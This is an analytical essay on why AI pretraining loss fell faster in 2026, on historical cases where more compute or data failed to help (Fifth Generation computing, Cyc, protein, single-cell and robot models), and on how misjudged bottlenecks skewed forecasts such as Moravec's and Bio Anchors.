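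On December 4, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the paper's author, also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but with a less distinct break, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared, but the shapes of the curves are still relevant to the 2024 diagnosis. If one leading developer's pretraining kept improving while another's stood still, the cause was probably specific to the second company rather than a limit that applied to everyone.

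### What changed in 2026

Larger runs would lower the loss even with unchanged methods. OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind each model, so this is hard to test. The best available evidence concerns Anthropic, which METR assessed in a separate report in early November. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while its training compute grew no faster than before. OpenAI could well be different, since its pretraining was further behind.

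Better algorithms lower the loss, as more compute does. Without compute figures, a run ten times larger and a method ten times as efficient look the same on OpenAI's chart. The two may also be hard to separate in principle if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the most valuable improvements only help at large scale.

*Better data* could include text written by other models, new licensed sources, or a different mixture of what the company already had. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. That choice matters a great deal for this record because the test set is code. Doubling the share of code in training would probably lower the loss on the chart, even if the model got no better at predicting anything else. And if earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, newer models trained on similar output might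 predict it unusually well.

*AI help with research* is the explanation with the largest consequences, since better AI could speed up the research that improves AI. According to Davidson, METR guessed that AI was the main reason for the faster progress at Anthropic, although it thought that other factors, whose details are redacted, had probably also contributed in late 2025. This explanation fits the timing of OpenAI's break less well, because a base model released in February or March 2026 depends on research done in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker research assistants. Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so he expected most of the effect to come later. AI help may explain part of the continued fall during 2026 better than it explains the start of the fall.

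gw (2026), a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a less dramatic account in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. During that time its researchers kept finding improvements and its compute kept growing, but neither reached a released model. Around March 2026 the company finished a model internally called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Having fixed its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply the whole backlog of improvements, then use the idle compute to scale up several times in quick succession. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for another one before GPT-6.2. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

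A backlog can produce a sharp break even if the pace of research doesn't change. METR's two lines imply an average fall of about 0.047 a year over the whole record. Suppose improvements arrived at exactly that rate throughout, but those found after February 2024 were held back and then released between February and November 2026. The average fall would be about 0.018 a year before the break and 0.17 a year after it, close to what METR measured.

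On this reading, the plateau came from failed training runs, and people mistook it for exhausted returns. But gw treats the failed runs as "basically common knowledge", which is weaker evidence than a record of them. GPT-4.5 was a large run that finished and lowered the loss, so OpenAI's trouble may have been partly in making such a model affordable. A backlog at OpenAI also doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too. There was probably another cause that affected both companies, and the backlog may explain why the break was so much sharper at OpenAI.

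The explanations predict different futures. If a backlog caused the steep fall, the fall should ease once the backlog runs out. Don't Worry About the Vase notes a further gap on OpenAI's chart between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased internal model, so the fall had not clearly eased by November, though one more model is too little evidence to tell.

### Capability scores followed a different course

If lower loss makes models more capable, their test scores should also have started rising faster in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, shows no break in its trend that year. Neither does METR's own index, which is part of the evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of that title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

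The main break in the ECI came with reasoning models in 2024, during OpenAI's flat stretch. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* found that this break was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled. Anthropic's slope doubled similarly only in late 2025. The blogger, nostalgebraist, suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, and doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the later acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task recent models can complete doubles about every three and a half months, compared with an earlier estimate of seven.

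OpenAI's models improved quickly while their pretraining loss hardly moved. Kaplan explains that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised the ECI a great deal but left the loss almost unchanged. Anyone who inferred from flat pretraining in 2024 that AI was slowing down had overlooked the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

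The indices didn't speed up again when the loss did, which is harder to explain. METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores without better pretraining, and the balance between that skill and pretraining has shifted over time at OpenAI. If the gains from longer answers slowed just as pretraining recovered, the total might have kept rising in a straight line. METR presents this only as a possible explanation, in a note that had less review than its reports.

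*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that the indices may also be biased towards straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do and developers train models in response to benchmarks. dprkay redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress in several ways and found that a one-off jump with a larger model family, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fitted well.

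### Which disclosures would settle it

OpenAI's chart records products rather than the training runs needed for a learning curve. A release date can come long after pretraining, and a company may build several releases on one base model, so a single pretraining result can appear as a flat line. OpenAI may also have used its better methods to lower costs, and the chart doesn't show when a model reaches the same loss at a lower cost. GPT-4o launched at a sixth of GPT-4's original price for input, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5.

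The measurements have problems too. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it. The same post mentions a concern about the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are 5 percent longer on average and nobody corrects for it, the loss per token rises by 5 percent for a model that predicts the text equally well. That would hide progress in 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

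A single company's code is also a narrow sample. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) note that any test text mixes domains with different kinds of language, so they built their benchmark, *Paloma*, from 546 domains. If OpenAI's loss had fallen just as sharply on law reports and novels as on its own code, a change in the share of code would be unlikely to explain the drop.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would separate the effect of larger training runs from that of other factors, and a few more records would help narrow down those factors.

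| Explanation | What OpenAI's records would contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | The 2026 models lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the earlier ones |
| Better algorithms | New recipes beat old ones when trained on the same data with the same compute |
| Better data | Old recipes recover most of the gain when trained on the new data |
| AI help with research | Researchers found most of the improvements after they began relying on capable agents, and at a rising rate |
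| Backlog | Researchers found most of the improvements in 2024 and 2025, and large runs from those years failed or went unreleased |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the size of each effect matters more than choosing one explanation. Testing the backlog explanation would require OpenAI to publish the dates, compute and losses of the runs it abandoned, and its reasons for abandoning them. Companies are least likely to discuss those runs, which probably gave people inside the laboratories the impression of a limit in 2024.

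## Cases where more compute or data did not help, or has not yet

Richard Sutton already knew how chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had turned out when he used them as examples of scale winning. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, quotes his conclusion that the breakthrough "eventually arrives". The four examples show that it can arrive, but estimating how often it does would also require counting the fields in which it did not.

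Suppose 100 research fields conclude that more compute or data would not help them, and 10 are wrong. Writers later describe all 10 mistakes, because they make good stories, but only 2 of the 90 correct judgments. Someone who reads all 12 accounts will think that fields get this wrong five times out of six, when the true rate is one in ten. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises when the outcome of a case affects whether anyone hears of it.

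Cases where more compute or data did not help are harder to count because some of them change with time. In 2005, faster machines would have seemed unable to help computer Go, but within two years they were helping. Some of today's apparent failures may also turn into successes, so it helps to separate the finished cases from the open ones.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason with knowledge. The project's research institute, ICOT, borrowed young engineers from the country's computer companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the number of engineers at around 100.

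ICOT wrote its programs as facts and rules in logic. For example, given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's, the machine infers that Ann is Carl's grandparent. A typical workstation of the early 1980s could make about 100,000 such inferences a second, and ICOT wanted at least 100 million. It designed KL1, a programming language that divides the work among many processors, and built special machines to run it.

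The Fifth Generation project's engineering worked. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes machines with about 1,000 processors in total, which ran programs dozens to hundreds of times as fast as a single processor. Feigenbaum et al. give a measured speed of 150 million inferences a second, about 1,500 times that of the early workstations.

Hardly anyone found a use for it. According to Feigenbaum and his co-authors, the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and the computer companies lost interest. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Wolfgang Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding scientific success but put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". He had followed the project since its planning stage and openly shared its vision, so he was unlikely to be biased against it. Shapiro (1992), another sympathiser, thought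 the applications proved that logic programming was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on a lack of time and partly on the artificial setting, in which people wrote applications they did not need.

John McCarthy had foreseen much of this. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published a book warning that the United States would fall behind Japan. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), McCarthy called parallel logic machines "a straightforward engineering task" and expected that part of the Japanese project to succeed. But he thought common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on it and was told that no one was.

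The extra speed probably helped so little partly because logical search grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a program can apply any of ten rules at each step, looking one step further takes ten times as many inferences, so a 1,500-fold increase in speed adds about three steps. People also had to write the rules, and a faster machine does not supply any they left out.

Parallel computing can help AI. Developers now train neural networks on many thousands of chips at once, but ICOT applied parallel computing to an unsuitable method. Another method might not have worked on ICOT's machines either, because they were designed for logic and were small by later standards. The project also never measured how usefulness changed with speed, so it produced no learning curve.

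The case is awkward for Sutton's argument. Logical inference is a general method that relies on search, so one could count the project as a failure of what he recommends. It could also count as a failure of hand-written knowledge, which he warns against. Both descriptions are fair, and his lesson is hard to test because people can choose between them once they know the result.

### Cyc

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical ideas. It started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, and then stopped finding worthwhile ones. Lenat came to believe that such programs stall because they contain too little knowledge about the world. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down ordinary knowledge by hand as statements in logic. Once it had enough of these statements,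 Cyc was supposed to learn the rest by reading books.

Lenat (1995) gives samples of what his staff entered, such as that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

*Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an essay by Yuxi Liu that estimates Cyc took about 30 million statements, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. In 1986 Lenat had estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules. It ended up with over 100 times as many statements, though not all of them are rules. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready. Lenat's company found paying customers, but mostly for work that other firms did with standard software, and Cyc never reached the stage at which it would teach itself.

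Cyc did not take part in public benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell whether it was still improving slowly when it had 30 million statements. They know only that 30 million were not enough to achieve what Lenat had promised.

The knowledge itself was worth having. Stephen Wolfram, who builds software for computing with facts, agrees in *Logic, Math and AI* that useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and asks how to encode it. At the start, Lenat ruled out learning such knowledge from text, arguing that nobody prints statements like the one about peanut butter, even in children's encyclopedias, because writers assume readers already know them.

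Lenat was right about programs that look for stated facts. A language model can learn that people wake up before they have breakfast without anyone stating it, because it learns to predict words, and stories describe people doing things in that order. The text that Lenat considered inadequate contained much of what he wanted, but no method available in 1984 could extract it. His staff had to enter every statement separately, so the last million took about as much work as the first.

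### AlphaFold 2 and the data biologists already had

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence is easy, but measuring the shape can take months of laboratory work. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Google DeepMind's first AlphaFold won in 2018, with a median score of just under 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

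The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein shapes, had grown by less than a fifth in between. Collections of sequences grew faster, so the method doesn't explain all of the improvement, but the method did change a great deal. John Jumper and colleagues, who described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021, gave the network a table of related sequences from many species. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network passes information back and forth between this table and its current estimate of how the positions fit together, then outputs the coordinates of the atoms. The first AlphaFold had predicted distances between positions, and a separate procedure then worked out the shape.

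Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy fell sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, but that having more than about 100 brought little further gain. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later rebuilt AlphaFold 2 as OpenFold and found that training it on the structures of about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full set, gave nearly the same accuracy.

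So a biologist who said in 2018 that the field mainly needed more measured protein shapes was wrong about what the best attainable method needed. The existing data was still essential, because AlphaFold 2 would have had nothing to train on without the archive that laboratories had spent five decades filling. AlphaFold 2 is only loosely an overlooked-method case, since the attention mechanism it adapted was just three years old.

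### Protein models that get bigger without getting more useful

A protein language model learns from sequences alone, usually by filling in amino acids hidden at random. Biologists can use one to guess which mutations will damage a protein, ranking a mutation as more harmful if the model gives the mutated sequence a lower probability. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, scores these rankings by their correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

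On that benchmark, Meta's ESM-2 models improved with size up to 650 million parameters, where the correlation was about 0.41. The 15-billion-parameter version, 23 times as large, scored about 0.40. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) still argues for building larger models. It notes that protein models' loss usually falls as a power law as they grow, and that they seem undertrained even after more training than a language model of the same size would need.

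These findings are compatible, because a model's loss can fall without the model becoming more useful. The model learns which sequences appear in the databases, and that depends partly on which species biologists have chosen to study. It can give a working protein a low probability because the protein's relatives live in a poorly studied microbe. A larger model may learn more of these accidents, which lowers its loss but doesn't help biologists. On this view the problem is the training objective, and size might help again under a better one. Whether size helps also depends on the task, since larger ESM models did get better at predicting protein shapes.

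Even a low loss may not require such large models. In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024), Serrano, Ciudad and Molina trained a model with 35 million parameters for a single pass over their data. It predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion parameters. They also found that the loss reached a plateau, which is hard to reconcile with the review's claim that protein models are undertrained.

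*Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested whether more sequences help by comparing 14 models of the same design, each trained on a different year's edition of a large sequence database, from 2011 to 2024. It checked the models' rankings of mutations against 213 sets of laboratory measurements. The average correlation peaked at 0.38, and it fell between the 2018 and 2021 editions even though the database gained a billion sequences.

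Laboratory measurements helped much more. When the team fitted a simple linear model to 10 percent of a protein's measurements, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80 percent it reached about 0.675. Both figures are somewhat inflated because mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and test sets.

Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not reached saturation, since their performance still depends on which sequences the database contains. That inference is weak because a saturated model would also produce a flat, uneven curve, and some of the ups and downs may be chance, since the designers trained each model only once. The result for beta-lactamase, a well-studied enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin, is better evidence, because the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years.

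They also found that new entries increasingly resemble old ones, so the number of sequences exaggerates how much the models have to learn from. There may be as many as a trillion species of microbe, and biologists have sequenced very few. A curve that is flat in more of the same sequences may not be flat in more varied ones. (This uncertainty also matters for laws that set separate compute thresholds for biological models.)

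### Single-cell models and a baseline that only adds

Biologists have now measured how active each gene is in many millions of individual cells. Several groups have trained large models on these measurements, hoping to predict how a cell will respond when someone switches a gene on or off (a perturbation). A good model would make many experiments unnecessary.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five of these models and two other neural networks. One data set contained the effects of turning up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. The paper compared their predictions with those of a rule that adds the two genes' separate effects. If turning up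 gene A raises the logarithm of another gene's activity by 1.0, and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5 for both together.

All seven models made larger errors than this additive rule. The rule can't predict interactions, where two genes together have an unexpected effect, so the models could have been useful there. But they were no better at finding interactions than a baseline that assumes the cell doesn't change at all. In a test on genes that were not perturbed in the training data, none of the models consistently beat the average of the perturbations in that data.

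The tests provide little evidence about the effect of model size, though a 4-layer version of one model did as well as a 33-layer version, which hints that more layers may not help. In 2024, Alan DenAdel and colleagues directly tested the effect of data quantity by training 375 models on subsets of a collection of 22 million cells. Performance levelled off at a small fraction of the full collection.

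Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also found that the linear model beat everything else when they gave it information learned from a perturbation experiment on a different cell line. Information from the atlases was hardly better than random numbers. A plausible reason is that an atlas records cells as they are. Two genes may be active together because one drives the other or because a third drives both, and these cases can look identical in an atlas, however many cells it contains. Switching one of the genes off can distinguish them.

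Other groups have repeated the main result. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* makes a similar comparison on four data sets for a related task.

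Defenders of the models answer that these are the wrong tests. Most genes barely react to a perturbation, so a model can get a low average error by predicting almost no change, which is of no use to a biologist. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites newer benchmarks on whose measures the large models do better, and states that "the jury is still out". The objection has some merit, though Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same ranking when they counted only the genes that changed most. They do acknowledge a separate limitation, that all four of their data sets came from cancer cell lines.

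If the shortage is in perturbation data, collecting more of it should help. In June 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model called State, trained partly on more than 100 million perturbed cells, and reported that it beat simple baselines. This supports the idea, but State also had a new design, so the data may not account for all of the improvement.

### Robots and the data gap

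Robot data is even scarcer. Goldberg (2025) estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model. The largest dataset pairing video with a robot's movements contained about one year of recordings. Goldberg writes that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

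The arithmetic assumes that data collection will not speed up and that robots need as much data as language models do. If collection started at one year's worth per year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years' worth in the seventeenth year. If it grew tenfold annually, the total would pass that mark in the sixth. Goldberg knows this, and his article is mostly about how to speed up collection.

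Goldberg doubts that simulation and online video are good enough substitutes for data from real robots. Simulators work well for robots that walk or fly but badly for handling objects, where the outcome depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that nobody can model accurately. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but it is very hard to recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. He would rather put robots to work now, combining learning with conventional engineering, and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. He accepts that Sutton will eventually be right and questions only how long that will take.

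Some makers of humanoid robots plan to train them on video of people working. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has founded several robot companies, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that this is the wrong data, because human hands depend on touch, which video does not record. The skin of each hand, he writes, has about 17,000 touch sensors. In an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and four times as long when her fingertips were numbed.

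Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Scientific American contrasts his forecast with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who called this "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia supplies chips for robots and Brooks's current company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

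If video lacks the information about force, more video will not help under any method, because the missing information puts a lower limit on the error. Lenat's experience is a reason to be cautious about assuming that video lacks it, since he thought text lacked common sense and it turned out to be there indirectly. A video of someone squeezing a sponge also contains some information about force. One could measure how much by training robots with and without touch sensors on more and more demonstrations and checking whether the gap in performance closes.

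In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues measured how robots' success at tasks such as pouring water scales with training data. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials. Success with new objects in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different objects and places in the training data. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. A laboratory that had recorded thousands of repetitions in one room could have concluded that it had enough data, when it needed demonstrations from more rooms.

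In November 2025 a start-up called Generalist AI announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, or about 31 years. This was roughly 30 times the size of Goldberg's largest data set, and came less than three months after his article. The company reported that prediction error kept falling as a power law, and that models with a billion parameters stopped improving with new data while those with 7 billion continued to improve. The company was describing its own product, and a low error in predicting movements is not the same as dexterity. Still, it reported improvement where Brooks expected little.

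Evidence from factory work is also inconclusive. The company Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant by late 2025. Loading parts is repetitive and needs little finesse, and Figure did not say whether the work made money.

### Does human design only move elsewhere?

Brooks challenged Sutton's whole argument within days of its publication. He wrote in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that convolutional networks were the great success of image recognition, and that people had designed them to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also have to choose the network, plan the training and label the examples, so he argued that human ingenuity just moves to a different part of the system. Brooks later made the same point about speech recognition, which starts from sound processing that engineers had developed for telephones,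 and about language models, which start from text already cut into tokens.

Brooks thought that making a network learn what convolution builds in would raise the cost "by many orders of magnitude". A direct test came in 2020, when Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a Transformer on images, with much less built in about how pictures work. After training on 1.3 million images, it did worse than convolutional networks. After 300 million, it did slightly better and had used less compute. So the built-in knowledge helped only until there was enough data. Similarly, AlphaFold 2 had rules about rotating shapes in space built into it, but AlphaFold 3 worked without most of them in 2024.

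The broader objection still holds despite these examples, because people designed the Transformer too. Whether it counts against Sutton depends on how widely a design can be reused. Engineers now use much the same network for text, recommendations, images and proteins, whereas Cyc's staff had to write a new statement for every new fact. A reader who replied to Brooks in 2019 thought the trick was to build in knowledge "that constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions", and added that it is not at all obvious how to do that. Convolution did this fairly well, unlike the hand-made patterns in early Go programs.

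Brooks also complained that Sutton ignored costs. He noted that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain runs on 20, and that chips were improving more slowly than before. Compute kept growing anyway because companies bought far more chips, but that does not settle whether it was worth the money. A hospital or a small laboratory may still do better with a method that needs less compute.

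### Can anyone refute the claim that some method would scale?

No number of failed methods can refute the claim that some attainable method would benefit from more compute or data. A believer can say that the Fifth Generation project failed because logic was the wrong method. If single-cell models fail, a believer can say that atlases were the wrong data. Sutton's "eventually" is also impossible to refute, because it sets no date.

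An argument that covers every method can refute the claim that more compute or data will help. For example, random errors in a test's labels set a minimum error rate for every program. If two causes produce identical data, no program can use that data to tell which cause produced it. Such arguments are rare, and each applies to only one task and one kind of input.

Failures can still make the claim less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a suitable method exists, and that if it does, five years of serious work would find it 60 percent of the time. After five years without success, the chance that it exists should fall to 29 percent, and after ten years to 14 percent. Someone who stays at 50 percent has to argue that the work wasn't serious, which is convincing only if they defined serious work beforehand.

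A claim can be proven false if it specifies a task, a measure, an amount and a date. For single-cell models, such a claim might be that by the end of 2028, a model trained on ten times as many perturbed cells will have half the addition rule's error on new pairs of genes. Biologists could first check whether this is possible by running the same experiment twice and comparing the results. If the two runs differ from each other almost as much as the addition rule differs from either, most of the rule's error is noise, and no model could do much better.

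The remedy for the selection effect is to choose fields before anyone knows how they will turn out. A historian could take every task on the programme of a large conference in 2015, note what the researchers said was holding them back, and check whether they were right ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this, so the share of such judgments that proved wrong is unknown.

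## How a wrong diagnosis enters AI forecasts

Every forecast of AI progress depends on a judgment, even if unstated, about what is holding AI back. Forecasters will predict too little progress if they treat today's flat learning curve as a limit and a method that scales is later found, and too much if they assume that scaling can still bring gains wherever a curve is flat.

The forecaster in the earlier example sees a 50 percent chance that a scalable method exists, and a 60 percent chance that five years of work would find it if it does, so the chance that it arrives within five years is 30 percent. We assume that programs now get 20 percent of some task wrong, and that in five years the current method would get 19 percent wrong and the new one 8 percent. The table varies the chance that the method exists and keeps the other assumptions fixed.

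| Chance that the method exists | Chance that it arrives within five years | Average forecast of the error | Arrival becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 19.0% | never |
| 20% | 12% | 17.7% | never |
| 50% | 30% | 15.7% | never |
| 60% | 36% | 15.0% | after 10 years |
| 80% | 48% | 13.7% | after 5 years |
| 100% | 60% | 12.4% | after 4 years |

The average error changes smoothly, but the date in the last column jumps from never to ten years away when the chance that the method exists rises from 50 to 60 percent. Two forecasters who publish only a median date can therefore seem to disagree much more than they do. The average is also misleading, because neither method would produce an error of 15.7 percent. Giving both outcomes and their probabilities is more informative.

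### Moravec's dates

Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation a human brain does, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict when a machine would match it. His estimate grew from 1 trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s.

Moravec's early forecasts assumed heavy funding. In the mid-1970s, he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the machine in about ten years. By the end of the decade, he expected it to take 20 years if AI received as much effort as the weapons laboratories. Nobody funded either project, so we can learn little from these forecasts about whether he had identified the right bottleneck.

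The 2010 date is a better test. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, invents a conversation in which Moravec, having just published his 1988 book, expects human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers will then reach 10 trillion operations a second. In 2004, Moravec noted that several supercomputers had already passed that speed, and that Virginia Tech had done it for about $6 million by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. The hardware was therefore ready early, but human-level AI did not arrive in 2010.

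Moravec's forecast missed because he misjudged the bottleneck. He counted the compute needed to run a mind but left out the compute needed to train one. Outside estimates put the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A machine doing 100 trillion operations a second, Moravec's later and higher figure for the brain, would need more than 6,000 years to do that much computation. In 2010 the field also lacked much of the method and data, and the supercomputers were not available for robotics.

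In the 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that the necessary hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s, which was about right. A graphics card that went on sale for $1,600 in 2022 can do roughly 80 trillion simple operations a second. AI models now outperform most people at mathematics and programming, though robots still can't match human hands. As with Hsu's forecast for Go, the date was more accurate than the reasoning, because training the models took data centres full of such chips.

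### Mathematics forecasts

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model they tested solved 6.9 percent. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. The researchers extended that trend and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent. They concluded that making models larger would be impractical and that the field probably needed new algorithms.

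Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, then commissioned predictions from professional forecasters. They expected a score of about 13 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Google's 540-billion-parameter Minerva model scored 50.3 percent in June 2022, about three years ahead of the forecast.

Minerva was a general language model that Google trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It wrote out its working, attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. With a single attempt, it scored 33.6 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that, with the training they had used, size alone would not be enough, but the remedy was mostly better data and techniques that already existed or appeared within months. Anyone who treated their curve as a forecast mistook the limit of one method for the limit of the field. By the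 end of 2024, reasoning models scored above 90 percent.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder contest, in which the best school students write full proofs. In early 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at no more than 8 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. In a forecasting tournament that year, the average estimate was 8.6 percent among specialists and 2.3 percent among superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

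One result can't refute a forecast of 8 percent, since such events should happen about one time in twelve. But it doubles the odds that Yudkowsky's model was better than Christiano's, and it counts about seven to one against the superforecasters. They probably misjudged the bottleneck, because the main advance was training models to reason at length, which let them use much more inference compute. This diagnosis is less certain than the one for MATH, because a probability alone doesn't show what obstacle a forecaster had in mind.

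AI has since moved from contests to research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. In December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

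### Biological anchors and the missing method

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to predict from compute trends when "transformative AI" would arrive. Her report gave it a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra began with several guesses at how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Some were based on the human brain, and the highest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was based on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then forecast how fast developers' compute would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount required. In her model, transformative AI becomes affordable when developers have as much compute as it requires.

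Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's forecast with what happened, using figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI. Her assumptions implied that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates for spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual rate was 200 percent.

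A simple calculation shows how much that one number matters. If effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹², it takes 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at the observed rate. Correcting only the algorithms brings it down to 13. (Her own model was more complicated, with growth rates that changed over time.)

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the image classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, which is a halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her forecast because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that nobody has built.

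The study also used a fixed and fairly easy target, AlexNet's level of performance. If a method's advantage grows with scale, measuring it at that level will miss most of what it does for the largest models. Part of Cotra's error was therefore misjudging the bottleneck, since she underestimated how much improvements in methods would add to each unit of compute. But the observed 200 percent comes from years when compute was growing quickly, and the same methods might have gained much less without that growth.

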